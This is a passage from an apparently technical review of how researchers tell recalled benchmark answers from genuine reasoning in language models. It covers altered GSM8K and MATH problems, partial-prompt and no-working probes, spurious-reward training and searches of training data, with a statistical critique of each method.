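Altered problems allow a closer comparison than a replica because each one has a known original. Srivastava and colleagues built an early set, functional MATH, in 2024. According to *MATH-Perturb* (2025), they rewrote MATH problems by hand as templates, so that a program can change the numbers and update the answers. An evaluator can generate new numbers for every test. Zhang and colleagues note that the results suggested substantial contamination of MATH, even in frontier models, but that such templates cover only a tiny part of the space of possible problems.

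*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) did the same for GSM8K. The researchers turned 100 test problems into templates whose names and numbers could be changed. For the James item, a template might read "[name] writes an [x]-page letter to [y] different friends twice a week", with x × y × 2 × 52 as the answer. Each template also has conditions, such as that a division must give a whole number. The researchers generated 50 versions of each problem, giving 50 sets of 100 problems, and tested 25 models.

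On the 100 original problems, 21 of the models scored above the centre of their range on the altered sets, often by more than one standard deviation. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues mention contamination as one possible cause and hypothesise that models can't reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

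GSM-Symbolic also describes as noteworthy how much scores varied between the altered sets, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B. Chance alone could produce a spread this large. If a model solves 80 percent of such problems, its score on a random set of 100 has a standard deviation of 4 points, and its best and worst scores on 50 independent sets would typically differ by about 18 points.

The same uncertainty affects the score on the originals. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* re-analysed the published results to account for it. For example, Phi-3.5-mini solved 88 of the 100 originals, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 80 to 93 percent, and its average of 82.1 percent on the altered items is within that interval. Of the 25 models, only three did significantly worse on the altered items, and one did significantly better. A combined test on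 seven fairly independent models, one from each family, gave some evidence of a general decline, with a p-value of 0.047 when it used the largest model in each family and 0.078 when it used the smallest.

### Whether altered items are simply harder

A drop can also mean that the alteration made the problems harder. The re-analysis on ICLR Blogposts found a clear example in the toy-collection template that Mirzadeh and colleagues use as their illustration. The original problem has a total of 62 toys and an answer of 14. The template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the answer from 85 to 200, so it can't generate the original problem.

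To estimate how much larger numbers lower accuracy, the re-analysis measured how often two models get plain additions wrong as the numbers grow. It predicted that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three steps of the toy problem right 86.6 percent of the time with numbers close to the original, and 82.1 percent with the template's numbers. This difference of 4.5 points is close to the model's whole drop on GSM-Symbolic, 5.9 points, though it comes from a single template. For Llama 3 8B, the predicted difference was only 0.8 points.

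Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, checked this across the whole dataset. They reran 20 of the models and found that the numbers in the altered problems were systematically larger than in the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range did not increase significantly. As a measure of a problem's numbers they used

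γ = Σ log₁₀(n),

summed over every whole number written in digits. The James item contains 3 and 2, so γ is 0.48 + 0.30 = 0.78. A version with a 24-page letter to 15 friends has a γ of 2.56. They then fitted the model

log-odds of a correct answer = α + βV + λγ + u,

where V is 1 for an altered problem and 0 for an original, and u is the difficulty of the template. The coefficient β shows whether altered problems are harder for a language model than originals with numbers of similar size.

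Without the γ term, performance changed significantly in 8 of the 20 models, before any correction for the number of models tested. With the term, the change was no longer significant in four of those eight. Phi-2 is an example of how the cause can be arithmetic. Its drop persisted when Długosz and colleagues reworded the example solutions in the prompt, but vanished when phi-2 wrote a program and a computer did the arithmetic. Arithmetic doesn't explain phi-2's gap on GSM1k as easily, because Zhang and colleagues had matched the size of the answers.

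For two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation for the drops except patterns learned in training. But the drops disappeared when they reworded the example solutions. A model that has memorised a question's answer should still recall it when only the examples around the question change. The researchers accept that extreme sensitivity to format could also be the cause, so the evidence for recalled answers is weak even for these two models.

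A better way to separate recall from difficulty is to apply the same alteration to problems that the models can't have memorised. If the alteration lowers scores by h points through difficulty alone, the drop should be h on a new benchmark and h plus the effect of recall on a contaminated one. Subtracting the first drop from the second leaves the effect of recall, as long as h is the same for both.

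*GSM-SEM* (2026) runs a version of this comparison on recent models by making semantic changes to known problems. Across 14 leading models, scores were consistently lower on the changed problems than on the original GSM benchmarks. Outside mathematics, the same method lowered scores by about 5 percent on part of BigBench-Hard (2022), hardly at all on LogicBench (2024), and not at all on NLR-BIRD (November 2025). We would expect this pattern if familiarity helps with older problems, but the benchmarks also differ in subject and complexity, so h may vary between them.

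Wrong answers on altered problems can also help detect recall, since a model that recalls will repeat the original answer. An evaluator can count how many wrong answers match the original and compare this with the number expected by chance. A high count would be much more specific evidence of recall than a drop in accuracy, especially if the original answer is an unusual number.

### Irrelevant clauses and changed structure

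Mirzadeh and colleagues got their largest drops, up to 65 percent, by adding a clause that seems relevant but shouldn't affect the answer. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9 to 63.0 percent. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this test in March 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses, and GPT-5.5 judged whether each was irrelevant.

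With all 945 clauses, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. But GPT-5.5, the first judge, accepted only 117 of them, rejecting many that a sensible reader might act on, such as a second price for the same item. With those 117, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero. Claude Opus, the second judge, accepted 36 percent of the clauses, compared with GPT-5.5's 12 percent, but the drops were still indistinguishable from zero.

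In any case, this test provides little evidence about whether a model recalled its answer. Adding an irrelevant clause to the original James item leaves the correct answer at 624, so recalling that answer would help the model.

Changing a problem's structure is more revealing, because it also detects a model that recalls a solution template and fills in new numbers. *MATH-Perturb* altered MATH's hardest problems in two ways. Simple changes keep the original solution method valid, while hard changes make it fail. A model that has learned a shortcut can solve the original and the simple version but not the hard one.

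*MATH-Perturb* acknowledges that the hard versions also require more advanced skills, and *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) describes them as somewhat more complex. Suppose James's weekly total, 12 pages in the first week, grows by one page every week. The old template still gives 624, but the correct answer is now 1,950, and the model has to sum a series to get it. A failure could come from recalling the template or from trouble with the series. Giving James two weeks off a year is a fairer test because it adds only one subtraction.

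The old answer is more ambiguous after a change like this than after a change of numbers, because a model that overlooks the two weeks off and computes everything else correctly also gets 624. The same applies to GSM8K+, Senatorov and colleagues' version with redefined operators.

### The memorisation score and its baseline

Xie and colleagues scored memorisation on knights-and-knaves puzzles as the share of all puzzles that a model solves in their original form but not after a small change. A low score is a sign of reasoning only if accuracy is high, because a model that solves nothing also scores zero.

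The score was higher when Xie and colleagues replaced part of a character's statement, which changed the solution, than when they changed names or the order of the statements. It reached about 80 percent for Llama 3 8B when they swapped the roles so that knights always lie. The researchers suggest that the model was still treating knights as truthful. If so, much of this score doesn't reflect memorisation of particular puzzles.

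Luck contributes to the score as well. If a model has memorised nothing and solves each version of a puzzle with probability p, it solves the original and fails the altered version with probability

p(1 − p).

This is at most 25 percent, when p is one half, unless the altered version is harder. The scores of about 50 percent on the hardest training puzzles are therefore well above what luck can explain. Xie and colleagues also found lower scores on unseen puzzles than on training puzzles.

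A researcher with pairs of GSM8K problems can correct for luck by also counting the pairs in which the model solves only the altered version. If b is the number solved only in the original form and c the number solved only in the altered form, the two should be about equal when the model recalls nothing and the versions are equally hard. A simple test is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

In an invented example with 100 pairs, a model solves both versions of 60, only the original of 20, only the altered version of 8, and neither version of 12. Then z is (20 − 8) / √(20 + 8), or about 2.3. Counting all 20 as recalled would probably misclassify 8 of them, and the scores don't show which 8.

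The score can also hide that the models were learning to reason while they memorised. As training went on, the memorisation score rose, but the models failed a smaller share of the training puzzles they had solved when those puzzles were slightly changed. This was possible because accuracy was also rising. If a model solves 20 percent of the training puzzles and fails 90 percent of those after a change, its memorisation score is 18 percent. If it later solves 80 percent and fails 60 percent of those after a change, the score is 48 percent, although its solutions have become more robust.

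Other experiments confirm that the models learned more than the answers to their training puzzles. Xie and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini on 10,000 puzzles with eight characters, showing it the solutions without any working. It then solved 52 percent of new puzzles of that size, compared with almost none before. Llama 3 8B improved on new puzzles even when every training solution was wrong, perhaps because each wrong solution still had some characters right. GPT-4o mini improved when up to half of its training solutions were wrong, but not when all of them were.

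So a high memorisation score doesn't mean that a model can't compute, and more training on a benchmark may strengthen both recall and computation.

### Using pairs as controls in a circuit study

Pairs of original and altered problems can show whether a circuit depends on the problem being familiar. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) used such pairs to test whether familiarity affects how well models recover from errors in their working, comparing GSM-Symbolic problems with the 100 GSM8K problems they came from. That study measured behaviour, but a circuit study could use the same pairs.

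The researcher would first run the model on both versions of every problem. Pairs that the model solves only in the original form are the best candidates for recall, except where the difference is due to luck. Pairs that it solves in both forms matter just as much, because the model may still have recalled the original answer, and only examining its internals can reveal this.

The next step is to find one circuit on the originals and another on the altered items, then test each on the other set. If the circuit from the altered items succeeds on the originals, the full model may still recall those answers, because a circuit that computes answers can also produce 624 for the original James item. But a circuit that only retrieves stored answers can't produce 832 for the 4-page letter. If the circuit from the originals fails on the altered items, it probably includes retrieval, or lacks part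 of what the model needs to compute.

Ablation gives a complementary test. Suppose the researcher disables the circuit found on the altered items, and the model can no longer solve the 4-page version but still answers 624 to the original. The model must then have another way of producing 624, most likely recall.

Both tests need a baseline, since circuits differ somewhat from one sample of problems to the next. GSM-Symbolic makes this easy because it has 50 versions of each problem. The researcher can compare two unfamiliar versions, such as the 4-page and 5-page letters, in the same way as the 4-page letter and the original. Only a difference beyond this baseline points to familiarity. The numbers should also be of similar size in all versions, or the circuits may differ because the arithmetic is harder in one version.

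Fresh replicas can also serve as a control, but only for whole sets, because their problems have no individual counterparts. *Excess Separability* proposes testing whether a model's residual stream separates GSM8K from GSM1k. It recommends first checking whether a classifier can distinguish the two sets using surface features alone. If the classifier does no better than chance, the sets are well matched, and a difference inside the model is harder to attribute to wording or length.

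A circuit that passes all these tests may still apply a recalled solution template to new quantities. To check for this, the researcher would have to add items with a changed structure, such as the one with two weeks off, and see whether the circuit still leads to the right answer.

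## Cut-off problems and answers given without working

Altering a problem so that its correct answer changes exposes recall. Two other tests keep the answer the same but remove something the model needs to compute it, either the end of the question or the chance to write out its working.

### Restoring the end of a question

In a partial-prompt test, the researcher gives the model the first part of a benchmark problem and lets it continue. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, illustrate this with a MATH-500 problem that begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only those words, Qwen2.5-7B continued with the original wording, "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?", then wrote a solution and gave the correct answer, 7 (the number of divisors of 24 greater than 1). Nothing in the prompt hints at 2²⁴, so the model had almost certainly seen the problem.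 Llama 3.1 8B turned the same opening into a different question, about divisors, and answered 16.

Wu and colleagues measured how often a model reproduced the missing text exactly and how often its continuation contained the correct answer. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B when given the first 60 percent of each problem.

| Benchmark | Qwen restores (%) | Llama restores (%) | Qwen answers (%) | Llama answers (%) |
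|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 | 53.6 | 2.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The gap between the models' answers on MATH-500 is weaker evidence than it looks, because this version of Llama answers only 1.6 percent of the problems correctly even with the full text. The instruction-tuned version, which is a fairer comparison, gets 43.6 percent right with the full text and 15.0 percent with only the first 60 percent of the text. Llama may have seen some of the problems too, but a model can also guess how a question ends. The first 60 percent of the James item is "James writes a 3-page letter to 2 different friends twice a week." This includes all the numbers in the problem, so a model that guesses the question can compute the answer, 624, without having seen the item.

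AIME provides the cleanest comparison because the 2024 and 2025 exams have the same format, and the 2025 exam took place after the release of Qwen2.5-Math. With the full text, the model solved four of the 30 problems from 2024 and five from 2025. With only the first 40 percent of the text, it gave four correct answers for 2024 and none for 2025. Lucky guesses are rare when the answer can be any integer from 0 to 999, though Llama got one AIME 2025 answer right through faulty reasoning.

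These results are strong evidence that Qwen can recite MATH-500 and AIME 2024 questions, but weaker evidence that it recalls the answers, since a model that restores the question about 2²⁴ can then count the divisors of 24. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves 72.2 percent of MATH-500 when given the full text. It restored 54.6 percent of the cut-off problems, so solving those at the same rate would give about 39 percent correct answers, but it answered 53.6 percent correctly. The extra correct answers may be recalled, or they may come from guessable endings or from restorations that differ from the original by a word or two. The problems the model memorised may also be easier than average.

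Many of Qwen's continuations included coherent solutions, some with Python code that nobody ran. Wu and colleagues infer that the training data may have contained the problems with detailed solutions. If so, the model could be recalling the working as well as the problem.

A model's failure to restore the missing text is much weaker evidence than a success. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, the base version of Qwen3-14B, which wasn't trained as a chat assistant, restored the rest for 43.6 percent of them. The finished model did so for only 7.4 percent, although both versions solved 74.0 percent of the full problems. The later training evidently changed how the model continues an unfinished question, but it can't have removed the problems from the earlier training data. Prompt format also affects the results. When Wu and colleagues put the cut-off problems in Qwen's chat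 template, the standard markup around a user's message, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's correct answers fell from 53.6 to 20.2 percent.

The test also fails when a problem's wording differs from the version the model trained on. In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Math the first 40 percent of GSM8K problems and sampled 16 continuations of each. At least one continuation contained the correct answer for 39.8 percent of the problems in their original wording, but for only 17.6 percent after rewording. A model trained on reworded copies would probably do just as badly on the originals.

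### Rewards that ignore correctness

Wu and colleagues ran these tests to explain a strange result from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model attempts many problems and receives a reward when an automatic check accepts its final answer. Earlier in 2025, Shao and colleagues had reported that Qwen's scores on mathematics benchmarks rose even with spurious rewards, which are unrelated to correctness.

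Wu and colleagues reproduced this on MATH-500. In one setup, each answer had a 50 percent chance of earning a reward, regardless of what it was. In another, the model earned a reward for matching a wrong answer that it had often produced. Both setups noticeably raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They did little for its instruction-tuned version, and either did little for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct or lowered its score.

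The researchers considered two explanations. Qwen might have memorised the benchmark, so that almost any training would prompt it to retrieve the answers, or it might be so good at mathematics that even noisy training helps. They argued that if the second explanation were right, spurious rewards should also help on problems Qwen had never seen.

To test this, they built RandomCalculation, a set of randomly generated arithmetic expressions that take between 1 and 20 steps. One of the five-step expressions is

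45² − (94/6) / ((76/4) / (19/5) − 35³) + 81²,

which equals 8586.00036544592. A model will rarely get every decimal right, so the reward for an answer a when the correct value is b was

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An answer of 8586 earns almost the full reward, and 8587 earns about 0.5.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and, separately, on 700 ten-step ones, holding back 300 of each for validation. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and passed the untrained model's best result in 16 attempts. Random and wrong rewards gave small, unstable gains on the five-step problems, but these faded on the ten-step ones. Performance collapsed when they rewarded every incorrect answer and no correct ones. They conclude that contamination was the main cause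 of the gains on MATH-500.

The experiment shows that spurious rewards don't improve Qwen's mathematics in general. It is weaker evidence for contamination, because RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in more than novelty. Its problems contain no words, require no choice of method and use a different reward. Shao and colleagues suggested that spurious rewards strengthen useful habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code. Such a habit could help with competition problems without helping with ten steps of long division. New competition problems, or MATH problems with new numbers, would better distinguish this explanation from contamination.

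Another explanation for the gain is that the model learned to cope with the prompt format. Wu and colleagues' own measurements partly support this. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 50.6 percent on MATH-500 with the chat template and 72.2 percent without it, so training that only taught the model to handle the template could add more than 20 points. Wu and colleagues accept that most of the apparent gain comes from this adaptation, since the trained model only reaches about the score it already had without the template. The instruction-tuned version scores 82.2 percent with the template and 83.6 percent without it, so it had almost nothing to gain this way, and training barely improved its score.

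Wu and colleagues still interpret the recovered points as recall, arguing that the template had blocked access to memorised answers. But the template also lowers scores on problems the model can't have memorised. With the template, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score, averaged over 16 attempts, falls from 9.5 to 5.8 percent on LiveMathBench and from 6.9 to 3.5 percent on AIME 2025. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B's score falls from 7.8 to 5.0 percent on LiveMathBench and from 7.9 to 0.6 percent on AIME 2025. These scores are low and the sets are small, but the template seems to interfere with computing as well as with any recall.

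Wu and colleagues also explain how random rewards could favour memorised answers. The training algorithm limits how far an update should move a token's probability, here to between 80 and 120 percent of its old value. With random rewards, the only systematic effect on the probability is a push back when it crosses a limit. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, so the pushes up and down roughly cancel. A token with a probability of 0.85 has limits of 0.68 and 1.02, and because its probability can't exceed 1, the only push is upward. Random rewards therefore raise the probability of tokens that were already likely.

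They found that the numbers in Qwen's MATH-500 answers had high probabilities even before the training, and attributed this to contamination. But a model also gives a high probability to an answer it has just worked out in writing, and any model gives lower probabilities to the last decimals of a ten-step calculation. The probabilities should therefore differ between the two benchmarks even without recall.

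The same problem affects their comparison of Qwen's responses before and after training. With random rewards, the overlap in wording (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.60 on MATH-500 and about 0.25 on RandomCalculation. With correct rewards it was 0.56 and about 0.2, so the overlap varies mostly with the kind of problem, not the reward. Comparing Qwen's outputs can't settle whether spurious rewards make it retrieve stored answers, because that is a question about its internals.

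### Asking for the answer at once

The other test gives the model the whole question but does not let it write any working. If the model still correctly answers a problem that normally takes several steps, it may have learned a direct link from the question to the answer.

Lan and colleagues turned this idea into a contamination test called the Zero-CoT Probe (CoT stands for chain of thought). With open models, they begin the response with the words "The final answer is:" and an opened answer box, so the model can only fill in the box. They instruct commercial models to give only the boxed answer.

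A model might also compute the answer without showing its working, so the researchers built a reference set by rewording each problem and changing its numbers. In one original problem, Jack has a 12-inch stack of six books with 80 pages to the inch, so each book has 160 pages. In the reference version, Emily has a 15-inch stack of five notebooks with 90 pages to the inch, so each notebook has 270 pages. A language model wrote these versions, and two others had to agree that each was correct. Human raters then checked 100 GSM8K versions and 100 MATH versions. They found one error in each sample and judged more than 90 percent of the versions to be as hard as the originals.

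The researchers first tested two models whose developers had disclosed training on the GSM8K and MATH training sets. They used problems from those sets, with GSM1k as a clean control.

| Model and problems | Original (%) | Reworded (%) | New numbers and wording (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM8K | 45.8 | 42.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH | 53.1 | 47.1 | 35.3 |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM8K | 29.8 | 27.6 | 22.2 |
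| DeepSeek-Math, MATH | 37.1 | 30.0 | 20.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM1k | 23.5 | – | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM1k | 16.0 | – | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM8K with working | 95.8 | 94.6 | 96.2 |

Changing the numbers in the problems lowered both models' scores on the familiar GSM8K problems, but did not significantly lower either model's score on GSM1k. When Qwen could write out its working, the gap between its scores on the original and altered GSM8K problems disappeared.

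Removing the working makes recall easier to detect because the gap between an old benchmark and its replica is r(1 − q), where r is the share of answers the model recalls and q is the share of problems it can solve unaided. Without working, q for Qwen on GSM8K is 33.4 percent and the gap is 12.4 points, so r is 0.124 / 0.666, or about 19 percent. With working, q is about 96 percent, and the same amount of recall would produce a gap of only 0.7 points. These figures again assume that recall is always right and unrelated to difficulty.

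The reference scores may also include another kind of recall. Qwen got 33.4 percent of the altered GSM8K problems right without working, but only 22.0 percent of the altered GSM1k problems, although the two benchmarks closely match in difficulty. Qwen may have done better on GSM8K because it recalled solution templates from the training set and only had to fill in the new numbers. If so, subtracting the reference score would remove this recall along with genuine computation.

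Lan and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math on six reworded versions of half the problems in Omni-MATH, an olympiad benchmark. When answering without working, the model solved 26.1 percent of the original problems in that half and 17.5 percent of their reference versions. In the other half, it solved 13.8 and 12.3 percent. The wider gap in the trained half shows that the test can detect training on reworded copies, which partial prompts tend to miss.

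They express the strength of the evidence as a "contamination confidence". It starts from the p-value for the gap between the original and reference scores. For p below about 0.37, they compute

B = 1 / (−e · p · ln p) and C = B / (B + 1).

C is an upper limit on the probability that the gap is real, assuming that a real gap and no gap were equally likely beforehand. A p-value of 0.05 gives a C of 0.71, and a p-value of 0.01 gives 0.89. C doesn't measure how many answers the model recalled.

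Lan and colleagues applied the test to the public test sets. GPT-4o scored 38.0 percent on MATH-500 and 32.9 percent on the reference version (C = 0.98). On GSM8K it scored 55.7 and 53.0 percent (C = 0.86). GPT-5.1's gaps were 2.0 and 1.2 points, with a C of 0.55 for both. They say they can't determine what caused the difference between the two models.

The result for Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500 shows that a model may be able to recite a question without being able to recall its answer. Without working, the model got 34.0 percent of the original problems right and 32.4 percent of the reference versions, a gap that could easily be chance. Yet Wu and colleagues found that the base version could restore more than half of these questions. The comparison is rough, because Lan and colleagues' main experiments used the instruction-tuned version. The model still gave the first token of the correct answer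 a higher average probability on the originals (0.36) than on the reference versions (0.27). Familiarity apparently made the right answers more likely without often making them the model's first choice.

A model can also pass this test while recalling everything. If it learned the James item with its solution, it may be able to recall 624 only after writing 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 2 = 12. Removing the working would then also prevent the recall.

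### Recall or silent computation on MGSM

Lan and colleagues treat silent computation as a confound and subtract it. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets out to measure silent computation, so it has to rule out recall. It tests three reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, on MGSM, which consists of 250 GSM8K problems in English and ten other languages.

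One study cut off each model's working at different points and asked for the answer. With no working at all, the largest model was right on about 20 percent of single attempts in English and several other widely used languages. With more of the working restored, many answers became correct before the working contained the answer. This suggests that the model often reaches an answer before writing it down, but memorisation could produce the same result.

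To separate the two explanations, Liu and colleagues took the problems that a model had answered correctly without working in at least one of ten attempts, and edited them in two ways. One edit raised a single number slightly, usually by 1 or 2, so that the old answer should be wrong. The other reworded the problem without changing its meaning. The table gives the English results, again with ten attempts per problem.

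| Model size | Old answer after number change, no working (%) | Same, with working (%) | Correct after rewording, no working (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31 | 25 | 70 |
| 14 billion | 27 | 16 | 86 |
| 32 billion | 32 | 20 | 81 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models memorised some answers but mostly recomputed them. They consider the figures for how often the models gave the old answer an upper limit on memorisation, because about 10 percent of the number changes left the correct answer unchanged. The small edits also make accidental matches more likely. If the correct answer moves from 18 to 20, a model making a rough estimate may well give 18 in one of ten attempts.

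However, the study didn't check whether the models' new answers were right. In 68 percent of cases, the largest model never gave the old answer after a number change, and this counts as evidence of computing even if all ten new answers were wrong. A model that had memorised the old answer would also stop giving it if its recall depended on the exact numbers in the question. Checking whether the new answers are correct would fix this.

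The rewording test is also weak evidence against recall, because recall can survive a change of wording. Lan and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math kept most of its advantage on familiar GSM8K problems after rewording, with 42.0 percent correct compared with 33.4 percent when the numbers changed too. A lower score after rewording doesn't prove that recall failed, either. A model that gets a problem right in 20 percent of attempts has an 89 percent chance of at least one success in ten, so it would fail about one in nine such problems in a second set of ten attempts, even with the wording unchanged.

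### When models can compute more without writing

The no-working test relies on problems that a model can't solve without writing out its steps, and current models can solve many this way. GPT-5.1 got 53.7 percent of the renumbered GSM8K problems and 37.6 percent of the renumbered MATH-500 problems right without working. Lan and colleagues checked that it produced no hidden reasoning and that its GSM8K answers averaged about 11 characters. Since GSM8K problems take at least two steps, GPT-5.1 must often do several steps without writing them. GPT-4o did almost as well, with 53.0 and 32.9 percent, so this ability grew little between the two models.

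Newer models may do more of their reasoning internally. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026), a study of how frontier models organise their reasoning, found that GPT-6 Astra settles elementary steps internally and writes out only the crucial ones. This finding doesn't show how many steps in a row the model can do internally, and on a familiar problem it might recall a step that it leaves out rather than computing it.

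These scores are percentages of problems solved, not counts of steps. RandomCalculation would suit a direct measurement, because its makers set the number of steps in each expression. An evaluator could ask for answers without working and find the number of steps at which accuracy collapses.

The table shows how the test's results change as a model that recalls 10 percent of the answers gets better at silent computation. The last column gives the share of the model's correct answers without working that came from recall.

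| Share it can compute silently | Gap between original and renumbered problems | Recalled share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5 points | 69% |
| 33% | 6.7 points | 25% |
| 54% | 4.6 points | 17% |
| 95% | 0.5 points | 10% |

At 95 percent, the expected gap on MATH-500 is two or three problems, too few to detect. The last column matters most for interpretability. A researcher who wants examples of recall might collect the problems a model solves without written working. If the model can barely compute silently, most of those answers would be recalled. If it is at GPT-5.1's level on GSM8K, about five in six would be computed, and a circuit found on them would mostly reflect silent arithmetic.

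The test separates recall from computation better on harder problems. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the largest model's average English score across all cut-off points was 0.75 on MGSM but only 0.18 on AIME. An immediate correct answer to an AIME problem is therefore much stronger evidence of recall than an immediate answer of 624.

There are also theoretical reasons to expect that models will stay unable to solve some problems without writing out the working. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves limits on what a transformer can do in a single pass through its layers on serial tasks, in which each step needs the result of the one before. It also argues that training can't compress the working for these tasks into a few tokens. Meaningless filler tokens don't help either. But the limits apply only to problems without a shortcut, and the James item is a product of four numbers, which a model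 can multiply in any order or partly in parallel.

The limits also depend on how the model is built. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a proxy for how much step-by-step work a model could do without putting it into words, roughly the longest chain of operations that doesn't pass through something people can read, such as a written token. In an ordinary transformer, the number of layers limits the length of this chain. A design that passed hidden states from one step to the next without writing tokens could have a much longer chain, and a correct answer without visible working would then be weaker evidence of recall, even on hard problems.

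Even short answers can leave some room for working. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), which compares short answers with full written working, notes that a model makes one pass through its layers for every token it produces. The study used a 32-token cap on some benchmarks, which allows up to 32 passes. Lan and colleagues require open models to fill in an answer box, which is much stricter, but a model that writes 624 one digit at a time still makes three passes.

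## Models whose training data are known

Testing a model with partial prompts, or asking it for answers without working, can only suggest that it has seen a problem. Some developers publish their training data, so researchers can search it for the problem. Researchers can also train a model themselves and decide which problems it sees. These two methods give the most reliable labels of exposure because they don't depend on how the model behaves, but they still don't show that the model recalls the answer.

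### Searching public training data

In an early case, the Llemma developers searched their own public training data for test problems. *Llemma* (2023) counts a match when a test item shares a 30-gram (a run of 30 consecutive words or tokens) with a document. The search found 348 of the 5,000 MATH test problems in OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, but only two GSM8K problems.

Such counts depend heavily on the matching rule. *MathPile* (2023) reports at least 195 MATH questions in the same collection. The James question has only 20 words, so a search for 30-grams can't find it. Searching for shorter runs finds more copies, but also more stock phrases. Of the 11 million generated questions in *TinyGSM*, 22 share a 13-gram with the GSM8K test set and about 38,000 share an 8-gram.

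A search of the training data can also show that a model is probably uncontaminated. Xu and colleagues searched the Pile, on which the Pythia models were trained. They found none of the 1,000 GSM8K questions they looked for and three of the 500 questions in MATH-500. Pythia is therefore a good uncontaminated reference for GSM8K and a slightly worse one for MATH.

A web page that matches a benchmark problem may not contain the answer. The Llemma developers read 100 of the matching pages. One had the benchmark's own solution, 49 had a different solution with the same answer, 9 had a missing or wrong answer, and 41 had no solution.

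They also compared the accuracy of their 34-billion-parameter model on matched and unmatched problems at each of MATH's five difficulty levels. The published figures add up to 60 correct answers on 370 matched problems. The model would also have solved about 60 if it had been only as accurate as it was on unmatched problems of the same difficulty. The margin of error is about 13 problems either way, so recall may have helped with a few problems, but not many.

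Olmo 3 is a more extreme case. Its developers searched the data for midtraining, a late stage that uses a smaller, more carefully chosen mixture, and found that GSM8K had leaked completely (*Olmo 3*, 2025). They then trained one model on 100 billion tokens of the original mixture and another on the same amount with the benchmark items removed. The model trained on the clean data did better on GSM8K.

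The developers of Marin, another open project, found GSM8K in their late-stage data, which came from a cached copy of the Olmo developers' mixture. They also saw no benefit from it, and they suggest that the leaked copies had a different format from the test prompts. The models may still have memorised some answers. Recall may have depended on the leaked format, or it may have been limited to problems that the model could solve anyway. Testing the contaminated model in the leaked format would help to separate these possibilities.

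On Minerva Math, a version of the MATH benchmark, removing the leaked items from the training data changed the score substantially. But the developers removed the benchmarks' training problems as well as their test problems. The clean model therefore lacked both legitimate practice and any memorised answers, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the change came from each.

### What exact matching misses

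Exact search misses reworded copies, and an audit from October 2026 suggests that the large majority of copies are reworded. In *What Should We Remove?*, Xin (2026) checked 16 public collections of mathematics problems for RLVR against six benchmarks, including GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME. Two reviewers labelled 594 pairs of training and test problems without knowing how any filter had classified them. The table gives the results for the 146 pairs held back for testing.

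| Matching rule | Flagged pairs that are real (%) | Real pairs found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact or nearly exact text | 100 | 7 |
| Plus shared word sequences | 70 | 30 |
| Plus similar meaning, loose threshold | 16 | 99 |
| Plus similar meaning, stricter threshold | 67 | 88 |
| Judgement by a language model | 98 | 98 |

The similarity rules compare embeddings, vectors that represent a text's meaning. At the loose threshold, 52 of 59 sampled removals were mistakes. Mathematics problems often resemble one another without being copies, so a researcher who used this rule to label a benchmark would mark many unseen problems as seen. The model's judgement worked much better. However, the percentages cover only pairs that one of the search methods had proposed, so they do not account for copies that every method missed.

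Xin's reviewers didn't count a problem with changed numbers as a copy. That is right for a study of recalled answers, since a version of the James problem with 4-page letters can't teach a model the answer 624, but it would be wrong for a study of recalled templates.

Spiesberger and colleagues use a broader definition. They call a training item a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, and they call training on such items soft contamination. They embedded all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1 percent sample of its pretraining data, retrieved the nearest matches to each test item, and had a language model judge them.

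They found semantic duplicates for every test problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76 percent of problems from the programming site Codeforces. They found none for MuSR, the benchmark of story puzzles. The reinforcement learning data also contained verbatim copies of about half the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark. The Olmo developers have since removed those copies.

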